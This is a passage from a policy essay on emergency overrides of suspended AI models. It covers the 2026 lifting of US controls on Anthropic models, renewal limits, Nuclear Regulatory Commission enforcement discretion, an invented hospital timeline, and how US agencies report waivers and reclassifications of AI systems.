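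On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments Anthropic made in return, taken from a letter seen by Reuters. The company would look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and that government researchers agreed its safeguards were very strong.

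The sequence of events remains hard to explain. Amazon's technique worked on Fable 5, yet the first model to return was Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Vetting the users may have made up for that, but nobody has explained how officials chose them. It is also unclear why officials accepted foreign employees of 100 organisations on 26 June when they had treated every foreign national as an unacceptable risk two weeks earlier. Semafor reports a separate concern that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China. A list of approved organisations would address that concern, but would do little about a fault in Fable's safeguards. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law didn't require it to (S&P Global (2026)).

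A Commerce spokesman defended the process by pointing to its speed, but Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, argued that the controls restricted only organisations that urgently needed to test their own systems. Some European politicians called the American power over access a "kill switch". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued, claiming that the department had exceeded its authority, but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

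An organisation left off the list had no published criteria to meet and no known way to apply. A hospital, for example, would have had to ask Anthropic to raise its case in talks mainly about something else.

### Expiry dates, caps and rising majorities

The Mythos 5 override lasted four days, so its apparent lack of an end date did little harm. If the talks had stalled, the list could have stayed in force for months without anyone having to review it. With an automatic expiry date, an override ends unless someone makes the case for continuing it.

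An expiry date does little to limit an emergency power if renewal is easy. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) notes that Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its creation. Israeli law limits each emergency to a year, but a simple majority in parliament can renew it indefinitely. The United States has been in one state of emergency or another for forty years, according to *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020). American officials have also repeatedly renewed emergency orders that keep power plants running.

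A drafter can cap the number of renewals. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to a single term of emergency powers, lasting at most six months. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three hundred years, none of whom broke the rule. A cap gives a hospital a date by which it must have a substitute. But if patients would still die on that date, the regulator may find another way to keep the system in use, such as reclassifying the hospital's version or withdrawing the whole order.

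Ackerman's proposal makes an emergency progressively harder to renew. He was writing about the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when governments detain people without the usual evidence. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

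Ackerman expected this to change behaviour well before anyone lost a vote. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has reason to use emergency powers sparingly from the start. Legislators who voted for the emergency when the public was frightened can oppose it later without looking weak. And a governing party can't easily campaign as the nation's sole protector if the emergency depends on its opponents' votes. He would give those opponents most of the seats on the oversight committees and immediate access to all the government's documents, so that they could judge for themselves.

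Ackerman would also lower the voting threshold only gradually after an emergency ends, on the same timetable by which it rose. Otherwise, a government could let an emergency lapse for a day, declare a new one and start again at a simple majority.

One reply, *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, argues that much of the scheme is vague, including which powers officials would hold. That matters less for an AI override, which concerns one model and a short list of users. A greater difficulty is that votes measure political support, which can fade while the need stays the same. A hospital with no substitute for the model needs it as much in the sixth month as in the first. A rising majority requirement would probably cut off an unpopular applicant, such as a prison hospital, before a popular one.

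Each renewal of an AI override could instead require stronger evidence. For a first renewal, the hospital might have to show a signed contract for a replacement. For a second, outside testers might have to try again to trigger the fault, and the override body might have to approve the renewal unanimously. Any further renewal could go to the legislature, because an override that has lasted that long is no longer an emergency measure. A new request for the same use within six months should count as a renewal, for the reason Ackerman gives.

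### How nuclear regulators let a reactor keep running

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used short, tightly limited overrides for decades. A reactor's licence specifies how long the operator may run it with a piece of safety equipment out of order. When that time runs out, the operator usually has to shut the reactor down. The NRC can issue a notice of enforcement discretion, which promises not to enforce the requirement for a brief period, although the operator is still breaking the terms of its licence.

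A shutdown can itself be dangerous. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019), an appendix to its enforcement manual, explains that reactors are safest either at full power or fully shut down, and that moving between the two can add risk. Keeping a reactor at full power for two more days while engineers repair a pump may be safer than suddenly stopping and restarting it.

An operator usually makes its request by telephone, on a recorded line if possible. The head of the NRC's regional office decides, with the agreement of headquarters, and NRC analysts assess the risk independently of the operator. Until the NRC decides, the licence applies in full, so an operator that runs out of time must start shutting down. The operator has to show that it understands the cause of the failure, that it could not reasonably have avoided the situation, that there is no time for an ordinary change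 to the licence, and that it will probably finish the repair in the time it requests. The NRC does not grant notices for planned maintenance.

The operator must also show that the extra risk is minimal. One measure is the added probability of damage to the reactor core:

added probability = (F₁ − F₀) × T

Here F₁ is the yearly frequency of core damage with the equipment out of order, F₀ is the normal frequency, and T is the length of the notice in years. Under the guideline, the notice should add no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million, to the probability of core damage. In an invented example, a broken pump raises the frequency from 1 to 6 in 100,000 per year. A three-day notice would add about 4.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the guideline, but a five-day notice would add about 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ and exceed it. A more dangerous failure therefore requires a shorter notice. The NRC treats the figure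 as guidance and also accepts a well-supported argument in words. An AI regulator would have to rely on such arguments much more, because its estimates of the risk of an attack could differ a thousandfold.

An operator that wants more than 72 hours must explain why the NRC can't process a longer-term solution in that time, and requests for more than five days should be rare. If a permanent change to the licence is under way, a notice can cover the period until the change is made. The NRC can extend such a notice only before it expires, and must put its reasons in writing. If the notice expires before the change is made, the operator has to comply with the old licence.

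The operator must send a written version of its request within two working days, even if the NRC has refused it. The NRC then has two working days to reply in writing. An inspector based at the plant checks what the operator claimed by telephone. The NRC may end a notice early for any reason, and must do so if later information undermines the case for it. The operator then has six hours to propose how it will return to complying with its licence. The operator can still be penalised for any violation that led to the problem, such as poor maintenance.

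The NRC posts its decision letters online. NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists them by year:

| Years | Notices granted, year by year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 17, 12, 12, 20, 2 | 63 |
| 2005–2009 | 3, 5, 2, 4, 2 | 16 |
| 2010–2014 | 1, 6, 5, 4, 10 | 26 |
| 2015–2019 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 8 |
| 2020 to 9 December 2025 | 1, 2, 4, 2, 5, 2 | 16 |

These counts leave out two refusals, one extension, and 54 entries from July 2002 that name individual people at the Dresden plant. The list doesn't include a reason for the fall after 2003, but it shows that overrides don't have to become more common over time. Outsiders can also use it to spot frequent users. The Wolf Creek plant in Kansas, for example, received eight notices and one refusal between 2007 and 2024. Operators discuss problems informally with NRC staff before requesting a notice, and those who then drop the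 idea never appear on the list, so two refusals in 26 years don't mean that the NRC approves nearly everything.

The NRC won't consider a notice for a reactor shut down under its special oversight for serious performance problems. The suspended model in the invented case is closer to that kind of reactor than to one with a broken pump, because testers have found a fault in the model itself. The NRC's deadlines and follow-up are worth copying for AI, but its practice of deciding by telephone is better suited to systems that were safe the day before.

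### A timeline for one hospital

The stroke hospital in the invented case needs the model for three weeks, until its new night staff start. The hospital applies to the regulator at 9 a.m. on a Monday (day 0).

| Day | Step | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The hospital applies with a signed statement from a senior doctor and a list of users and tasks. A tester starts trying to trigger the fault on the isolated copy. | The test has to come before any patient or outsider is exposed to the fault. |
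| 1 (Tuesday, 9 a.m.) | The regulator grants a provisional override for seven days. | Day staff can cover one extra night, but not a week of them. |
| 3 (Thursday) | The hospital hands over its full evidence. | Two working days are enough to collect records that already exist. |
| 4 (Friday) | The regulator sends the tribunal its reasons and the health ministry's findings. | The tribunal has the weekend to read them before Monday's hearing. |
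| 8 (Tuesday, 9 a.m.) | The tribunal extends the override to day 28, or it lapses. | A week limits the harm from a hasty approval. |
| 14 (Monday) | An inspector reads the logs and checks progress on hiring. | Two weeks remain to find another solution if hiring has slipped. |
| 21 (Monday) | The new staff start. This is the last day to request a renewal. | The tribunal gets a week to decide, as it did the first time. |
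| 28 (Monday, 9 a.m.) | The override expires. | The new staff have had a week to take over. |
| 35 (Monday) | The inspector confirms that the hospital has deleted its copy. | The hospital needs a few days to save the logs first. |

If the regulator misses its deadline on day 1, the request should go straight to the tribunal, which has one more day to decide. This way, the regulator's silence counts as neither refusal nor approval.

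The end date depends on when the benefit runs out. In the earlier balance-test example, a hospital expected two more deaths a month without the model, and 0.6 a month from running it on an isolated network. Suppose those figures apply here and the new staff cover half the nights in their first week. The model would then prevent about 0.23 deaths that week and cause about 0.14, so a one-week overlap is narrowly justified. After that the staff cover every night, and each further week adds 0.14 expected deaths for almost no benefit.

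Isolation makes the expiry date harder to enforce, because the developer can't switch off a copy that it can't reach. The copy should therefore need a digital key to run, and no key should last beyond day 28. The first key should last only until day 8, so that the model also stops if the tribunal fails to decide.

### If the tribunal finds the override unjustified

Suppose the health ministry discovers on Friday that another hospital across the city has had spare night doctors all week who could read the scans remotely. The applicant hospital had a workable alternative, so on day 8 the tribunal refuses to extend the override, and the original order binds the applicant again.

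The model shouldn't shut down while a patient is in the scanner. The hospital could have six hours to send its scans to the other hospital, the same time the NRC gives an operator to propose how it will return to compliance. If someone is already exploiting the fault, the hospital should stop the model immediately and call in whatever doctors it can. A pending court appeal should not keep the model running unless a judge orders it.

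The hospital also has a week of results that it can't discard. Doctors should reread the scans, starting with those in which the model found no stroke. A doctor has already looked at the scans the model flagged, but a stroke it missed may still be untreated. The hospital should keep the logs for investigators.

Penalties should depend on why the override was wrongly granted. If the hospital told the truth and the regulator failed to ask the neighbouring hospital, nobody should be punished for using the model that week. Otherwise, hospital lawyers would advise against relying on any override until the tribunal had confirmed it, which would defeat the purpose of a quick first decision. If the senior doctor knew about the spare night staff and left them out of the signed statement, the hospital should pay a fine and the cost of rereading the scans.

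The regulator must then check its other decisions. If it allowed three more hospitals to run the model because it also believed that nobody nearby had spare staff, it should reopen those cases within a day or two, without waiting for their own reviews. If the mistake is discovered only after an override has expired, doctors still need to reread the scans, and the tribunal should take the finding into account if the hospital applies again.

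## Reporting how often overrides are used

A hospital's file can show whether one override was justified, but whether the suspension as a whole still holds matters more to the organisations that stopped using the model without asking for an exception. To judge that, they need totals for all overrides. If nobody has a duty to publish these totals, outsiders may never learn whether anyone used the power at all, as with the Pentagon's exemptions from its ban on Anthropic's products.

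### A report for the invented case

Suppose the regulator publishes the figures below two weeks after its order, while every override it has granted is still running.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Requests | 24 (10 hospitals, 8 network operators, 6 commercial firms) |
| Granted | 9 (6 hospitals, 3 network operators) |
| Refused | 12 |
| Withdrawn before a decision | 3 |
| Renewals | 9, one for each override |
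| Duration so far approved | 27 days for each hospital, 14 for each network operator |
| Grounds | Danger to patients (6), failure of an essential service (3) |
| Incidents during overrides | 1 wrong scan report, which a doctor caught |
| Organisations reclassified as outside the order | 30 |
| Use still running | 15.5% of the queries sent before the order |

A minister could truthfully say that only nine of the 400 organisations (2.25%) have overrides. A critic could reply that the regulator approved 37.5% of the requests, and that those nine organisations sent 38% of all queries before the suspension.

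Neither of them has mentioned the 30 organisations that use the model inside an office software package. These organisations never applied, because the regulator decided that the package was a different product, which the order had never covered. Including them, 39 organisations, or 9.75%, still run the model.

| | Organisations | Share of the 400 | Share of queries before the order | Queries now, as a share of the earlier total |
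|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 9 | 2.25% | 38% | 9.5% |
| Reclassified | 30 | 7.5% | 6% | 6% |
| Total | 39 | 9.75% | 44% | 15.5% |

The nine organisations send far fewer queries than before because their overrides cover only certain tasks, which made up a quarter of their earlier use. The 30 reclassified organisations, which have no such limits, now send about 39% of the remaining queries. None of them has to take the precautions that the regulator requires of a hospital.

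The share of use that overrides restore also affects whether the developer repairs the model. In the earlier calculation, repair cost 7 and a full return to the market was worth 10. Assume that revenue is proportional to queries. If the nine overrides restored all of their holders' earlier use, the developer would keep 38% of its revenue during the suspension. Repair would then gain it only 6.2 more, which is less than the cost, so it would not fix the fault. With the same nine overrides restoring only 15.5% of the model's earlier use, repair gains the developer 8.45, which is more than the cost.

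### Counting rules

The regulator should fix its counting rules before the first request arrives, when it doesn't yet know which rules would make its record look better. It could define earlier use, for example, as average use over the four weeks before the order. If it chose the period afterwards, it could pick the busiest month of the year and make the remaining share look smaller. The developer can supply the totals for its own servers, but figures for isolated copies have to come from the hospitals' logs.

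The regulator should list renewals separately from grants. If it adds the two together, it will report nine overrides with nine renewals as 18 overrides, and the public may think that 18 organisations had emergencies. If it leaves renewals out, a six-month override and a one-day override will look the same in the report.

Withdrawals matter because officials can persuade applicants to drop weak requests. In the invented case, three applicants withdrew, and the regulator approved 9 of the 21 requests it decided, or 43%. A regulator that discouraged every hopeless request would approve nearly all the rest and look lax, although it might be stricter than one that let everyone apply and refused most requests.

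An incident count of zero means little unless someone has checked for incidents, so the report should give the number of overrides whose logs an inspector has read. It should also distinguish a count of zero from a missing entry. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' unofficial reconstruction of US government data, follows this rule by recording "not stated" where an agency left a safeguard field empty, since an empty field doesn't prove that the agency skipped the work.

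Reclassification is the hardest item to define, because the official who relabels a system will often believe that the order never applied to it. A workable definition is any decision after the order that removes a system or user from its scope without a finding that the fault is fixed. The report should give the old and new labels, the reason for the change and the number of users affected. Some of these decisions will be correct, and publishing the reasons lets outsiders judge which.

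### What US agencies did instead of granting waivers

American federal agencies have produced the fullest public record so far of how officials use a power to waive AI safety rules. OMB's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, lets an agency's chief AI officer waive one of its required practices for a high-impact system on the grounds described earlier. The officer can't delegate the decision and must recertify each waiver every year. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the agency must send OMB its scope, justification and supporting evidence. The agency must also publish a summary, or state publicly that it has no active waivers.

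Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices for their high-impact systems or safely stop using them. They also had to publish summaries of their waivers by that date, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compared four agencies' compliance plans in March and found that the Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington expected to grant no waivers. Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had any.

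FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, then asked 28 agencies what they had done. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most inventories, the lists of AI uses that agencies publish, didn't mention waivers. The Department of Energy was "one of the only agencies" with a waiver in use. It excused a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which searches documents for lessons from past work, from independent review. But the department had labelled the tool not high-impact, so the review was not compulsory. The waiver may have been unnecessary, or the officials who granted it may have doubted the label.

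A small number of waivers would be good news if the agencies had met every requirement, and some reported that they had. Labor listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents, and told FedScoop that it had paused or ended any use that didn't meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It also moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements.

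The Department of Energy relabelled two deployed high-impact uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well be right, since an office assistant or a filing system seldom decides anything about a person's rights or safety, but a count of waivers would not include any of the three.

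Other systems kept running without a waiver or a new label, although the memorandum required agencies to switch them off or formally excuse them. The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Such cases have the effect of an override, although no official has taken responsibility for one.

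The different routes place very different demands on an agency:

| Route | Who decides | What the official must do | What the public should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The chief AI officer in person | Assess the risk in writing, report to OMB within 30 days, recertify every year | A summary and a justification |
| Finding that a presumed high-impact use isn't one | An appropriate agency official | Notify the chief AI officer in writing; OMB sees the finding on request | The label, and a summary |
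| Return to a pilot | The chief AI officer | Certify a programme of limited scale and duration | The new stage in the inventory |
| Return to pre-deployment | The agency | Stop operational use | The new stage in the inventory |

M-25-21 requires agencies to publish summaries of both their findings and their waivers, but OMB's 2025 reporting instructions repeat that requirement only for waivers. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) asked for information on determinations, extensions and waivers. An official who wants to keep a system running now has a reason to relabel it rather than seek a waiver, just as governments in trade disputes preferred antidumping cases to the escape clause. The record doesn't prove that any particular official acted for this reason.

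### Extensions and findings

A count of waivers can leave out a lot, as the extensions allowed by the 2024 instructions show. Under the Biden administration's version of the rules, agencies had to adopt the required safeguards by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system, but OMB could allow up to another year. By 16 December, agencies had identified 227 uses that affected people's rights or safety, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. OMB had extended the deadline for 206 of them, or 91%.

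Each extension let an agency keep running a system it would otherwise have had to switch off. OMB looked at why the agency had missed the deadline, how it would reduce the risk in the meantime, and which government services a shutdown might interrupt. An override body could sensibly ask the same questions. However, agencies most often requested more time for independent evaluations, reducing emerging risks and impact assessments, so they were running systems without the checks that might have revealed a serious fault. A report limited to waivers would have left out almost all of this.

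In their 2025 inventories, agencies listed about 3,600 AI uses, of which 445 were high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that they placed another 110 in a category for uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency has decided are not. Agencies thus excluded 110 of the 555 uses that might have needed safeguards, or about one in five. Many explained that the system's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called that definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the earlier policy, argued that it would be easier to ask whether a system was part of the decision-making process at all.

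Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) tracked individual uses from one year to the next by matching more than 1,000 entries by agency and name. Of the uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Eight others gained one. The legal definition had changed between the two years, so some of the 32 would have lost their label even if officials had applied the new wording carefully. The entries had to be matched by name because many uses had no stable identifying number. A regulator can avoid this problem by giving each suspended system a number that stays the same if its label changes.

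A single piece of advice can reclassify AI systems in dozens of agencies. Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't belong in the high-impact category. If the regulator in the invented case issued general guidance about office software, it should estimate how many organisations the guidance had released from the order and add them to the 30.

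### The Department of Homeland Security

Homeland Security published its updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. The inventory listed more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared it with the January version and found that the department had raised a search tool for airport security staff to high-impact. The department had also lowered the label of a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, explaining that the output was not a principal basis for any decision.

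Customs and Border Protection lowered the label on a mobile identity tool used at the border without explanation and erased the safeguard information it had supplied. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader back to the pilot stage, where safeguards are mostly optional, and deleted its safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". The inventory showed that the reader had been operational since September 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that a pilot must be limited in scale and duration.

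FedScoop could spot the deleted fields because it had the January inventory. A reader with only the July version would not know they had ever existed, so a public register of overrides should keep every old entry and mark what changed. It should take the same care with dates. The July inventory listed an ICE translation tool used in immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025, but the January version had listed it as in pre-deployment. For part of that time, readers of the official record would have believed the tool was not yet running.

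The Department of Justice disclosed less. According to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026), the FBI had completed none of the required practices for the nine deployed high-impact uses in its January inventory, and the department had not posted an update after the deadline. The FBI's chief AI officer said at a conference that there were 139 approved uses, but the inventory had listed 50. A spokesperson said later approvals would appear in the next annual inventory. An annual report may disclose a month-long override long after anyone could have objected to it.

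In September 2026, a revised Homeland Security directive widened the waiver power of the department's chief AI officer, who can now waive any requirement of the directive, including its list of prohibited AI uses. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the officer must coordinate with relevant officials, document the technical and operational reasons for a waiver, and stay within the law and government-wide policy. One of the prohibitions covers improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. ICE had recently awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people, though a spokesperson said the agency would check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

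Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer could lift a prohibition with no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. That criticism could apply to any override power, including the one proposed here, so his stronger objection is to the missing safeguards.

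M-25-21 covers some of these waivers. Because the officer has to follow government-wide policy, a waiver of the memorandum's safeguards must still be reported to OMB and, in summary, to the public. But the department's prohibitions are separate rules, and waiving one doesn't appear to trigger either duty. The directive also covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems, which are largely outside the memorandum's safeguard rules. A better reporting rule would therefore apply to every exception from an AI prohibition or suspension, whichever document the official relied on. It would also need someone to enforce it, since Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded in October that the department and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

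### Reports on facial recognition, surveillance and weapons

Unlike the American waiver rules, European law requires reporting the number of refusals. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person, preventing an imminent threat to life, or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In urgent cases, police may start before getting approval but must request it within 24 hours.

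Police must notify the national market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. Every year, those authorities report to the Commission the number of requests for approval decided and the results, and the Commission publishes an annual report based on the combined national figures. Readers can use these figures to calculate how often judges refuse. The reports leave out sensitive operational data and need not give the size of an operation, so one approval might cover a single station entrance for an hour or a city centre for a week.

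A low figure can mislead here too. The exceptions exist only in countries whose own law allows them, so a country with no reported uses may have cautious police or no such law. Police might also try to escape the rule by processing the video a few minutes late and calling the system retrospective. To prevent this, the Act's drafters included limited short delays in the definition of "real-time". Whoever drafts an AI suspension could likewise use its definitions to rule out the most obvious form of reclassification in advance.

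Some American cities require a report each time a department uses surveillance technology in an emergency. Under San Francisco's surveillance ordinance, a city department normally needs approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, before it uses new surveillance technology. In an emergency it may use the technology without approval, but must stop within seven days, or sooner if the emergency ends, and send the board a written account. In Oakland, the police and other city departments report emergency use to the city's privacy commission. Unlike annual totals, an account of one incident can explain what the technology did and whether it helped. But these accounts cover only the uses that a department admits were emergencies, so a city also needs a list of all the surveillance technology the department uses.

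Reports on waivers for autonomous weapons go to a much smaller audience. M-25-21 leaves AI in national security systems to other policies, among them the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. That directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has required the department to tell the congressional defence committees which weapons it approves and which reviews it waives. Committee members can read details that would be dangerous to publish, and they control the department's budget, but the public has to trust them to object if the waivers become routine.

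An AI regulator could combine these methods by publishing totals, issuing a written account after each override, and giving a legislative committee whatever has to stay secret.

### What can stay secret

If the regulator names a power company running a model with a known fault, it tells attackers where to look. Naming a hospital carries a similar risk, though a smaller one if the model runs on an isolated network. The regulator can publish the totals, the grounds and the kind of organisation immediately, and withhold the name until the override has ended and an inspector has confirmed that the copy is gone. In the stroke hospital's timeline, that would be day 35. Renewing the override would postpone that date, so the law should also set an outer limit, perhaps six months, after which only the tribunal could keep a name secret.

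Numerical bands, such as "5 to 9 overrides", hide exact figures but work badly when the numbers are small. If the lowest band were "0 to 24", the regulator in the invented case would publish the same report whether it granted none of the 24 requests or all of them. Hiding a single figure may not work either. If the report gives nine overrides in total, six for hospitals and none for commercial firms, anyone can work out that network operators received three. The regulator would have to hide a second figure or merge two groups. Bands are more useful for query volumes, where "5% to 10% of earlier use" gives the public most of the information it needs.

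More sensitive details can go in a classified annex for legislators or an auditor with security clearance. The public part should then state that the annex exists and how many overrides it covers. Under a similar rule in OMB's 2025 instructions, an agency that withholds an AI use from its public inventory must still publish how many uses have at least one waived requirement, and how many requirements it waived for each. The instructions also forbid agencies to withhold a use to conceal inefficiency or a breach of the law, or to avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics counts 24 withheld entries in the 2025 inventory, 15 of them from NASA, so the agencies that report have made little use of the exception. The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

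Secrecy does more damage when it covers the rules themselves. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, and his administration then drew up a framework for frontier models. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that by August a new process for those models was taking shape, with many of its details confidential. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described it as a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to the text, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

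If a framework's rules are unpublished, outsiders can't count the exceptions to them. When a developer releases a model, they can't tell whether the developer met the conditions, received an exception, or built something the framework doesn't cover. Officials have a fair reason to hide the details of a test, because a developer could train a model to pass it and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the government has found. That reason doesn't justify hiding the list of covered models, the name of the official who decides, or the existence of a power to make exceptions. Without those facts, the public couldn't interpret even an honest report of "no overrides".

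### Whether publication discourages needed overrides

The main argument against publishing all this is that it may discourage people from using overrides when they should. An official who expects hostile press coverage may refuse a justified request or delay it until the emergency has passed. Applicants may also hold back, because a hospital that asks for an override admits that it depends on a faulty model and has no backup, which may interest its insurer, its patients and their lawyers. If a hospital doesn't apply and then copes badly without the model, its patients are harmed.

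Supporters of publication can reply that an override is supposed to carry some penalty for the official, as it does in Lohmann's model. A report that gives only the number of overrides embarrasses an official as much for a good override as for a bad one, but if it also gives the grounds, the evidence on alternatives and the safeguards, outside experts can defend a good one. The objection is therefore strongest against reports that give only a count.

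A report that lists incidents during overrides but omits what happened to refused applicants can also push officials towards refusal, because only an approval can make them look careless. The regulator should follow up its 12 refusals and publish the results, including any harm to patients because a hospital had lost the model. It will sometimes find that a refused applicant managed well, which is useful evidence about alternatives for the next request.

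Delaying publication of a hospital's name removes much, but not all, of the deterrent, because the public learns about the override only after the emergency is over. The hospital should still tell its own patients when a suspended model is reading their scans. They have a stronger claim than the public to know, and the hospital can tell them directly without being named in a national register.

The American waiver record can't show whether publication deters overrides. Agencies had to publish their waivers and granted hardly any, as we would expect if publication deterred them. But agencies also had easier ways to keep a system running, such as reclassifying it, and some kept using their systems without a waiver or a reclassification. To test for deterrence, a regulator would have to publish reclassifications as openly as waivers and see whether officials started asking for waivers again.

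## Overrides of a developer's own pause

A developer that pauses its own model can usually restart it without anyone's permission and, unlike a regulator, has a financial reason to do so. Suppose the developer in the invented case had found the fault itself and withdrawn the model before the regulator acted. The 10 hospitals would have no tribunal to turn to. The developer could restore their accounts, restore all 400 or ignore the hospitals' request, subject mainly to its contracts. The only penalty for overriding the pause would be whatever customers, staff and investors imposed if they found out.

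An exception to a company's own pause is still an override if the pause continues for everyone else, for example when one team may use a model that other staff may not. But executives who can end the whole pause at any time have little need for an override. The main limit on them is the company's published policy on when it will withhold a model.

### Who inside the company decides

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model met the company's conditions for release. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need the trust's consent. The trust was a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who were to choose most of its directors. Employees could report breaches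 of the policy to the officer anonymously.

In April 2026 Anthropic allowed the trust to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports, in which the company assesses how dangerous its models are, and to approve the reviewers. These powers may help the trust discover a bad decision to restart, but it would probably have to work through the directors to stop one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) leaves the decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this arrangement may not last. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) sends plans for handling a dangerous model to councils inside Google and doesn't name a single person who can approve an exception.

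A board may also have less power over its chief executive than the documents suggest. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. That dispute wasn't about a pause, but directors who tried to prolong one could meet similar resistance. At Anthropic they would also face public shareholders. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, which allows them to prolong a pause but doesn't oblige them to.

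Some of these policies now have legal weight. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. But the developer writes the framework and can keep a stricter policy outside it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework that set no binding rules for using models inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, lists this among several criticisms that Amodei answered at length.

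### Clauses on rivals and emergencies

In its first scaling policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It also described an extreme emergency in which it might loosen its restrictions. Later policies, at Anthropic and elsewhere, allowed exceptions for more ordinary reasons.

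| Policy | When the company might relax its rules | What it promised to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent, and AI would help the defence | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make the case publicly |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
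| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | No promise specific to this case |

Anthropic's 2023 passage comes closest to an emergency override because it describes a specific harm and involves someone outside the company, although it sets no time limit. The 2025 clauses depend on what competitors do, and a competitor with weaker safeguards may exist at any time. OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of the three because they include a public announcement, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

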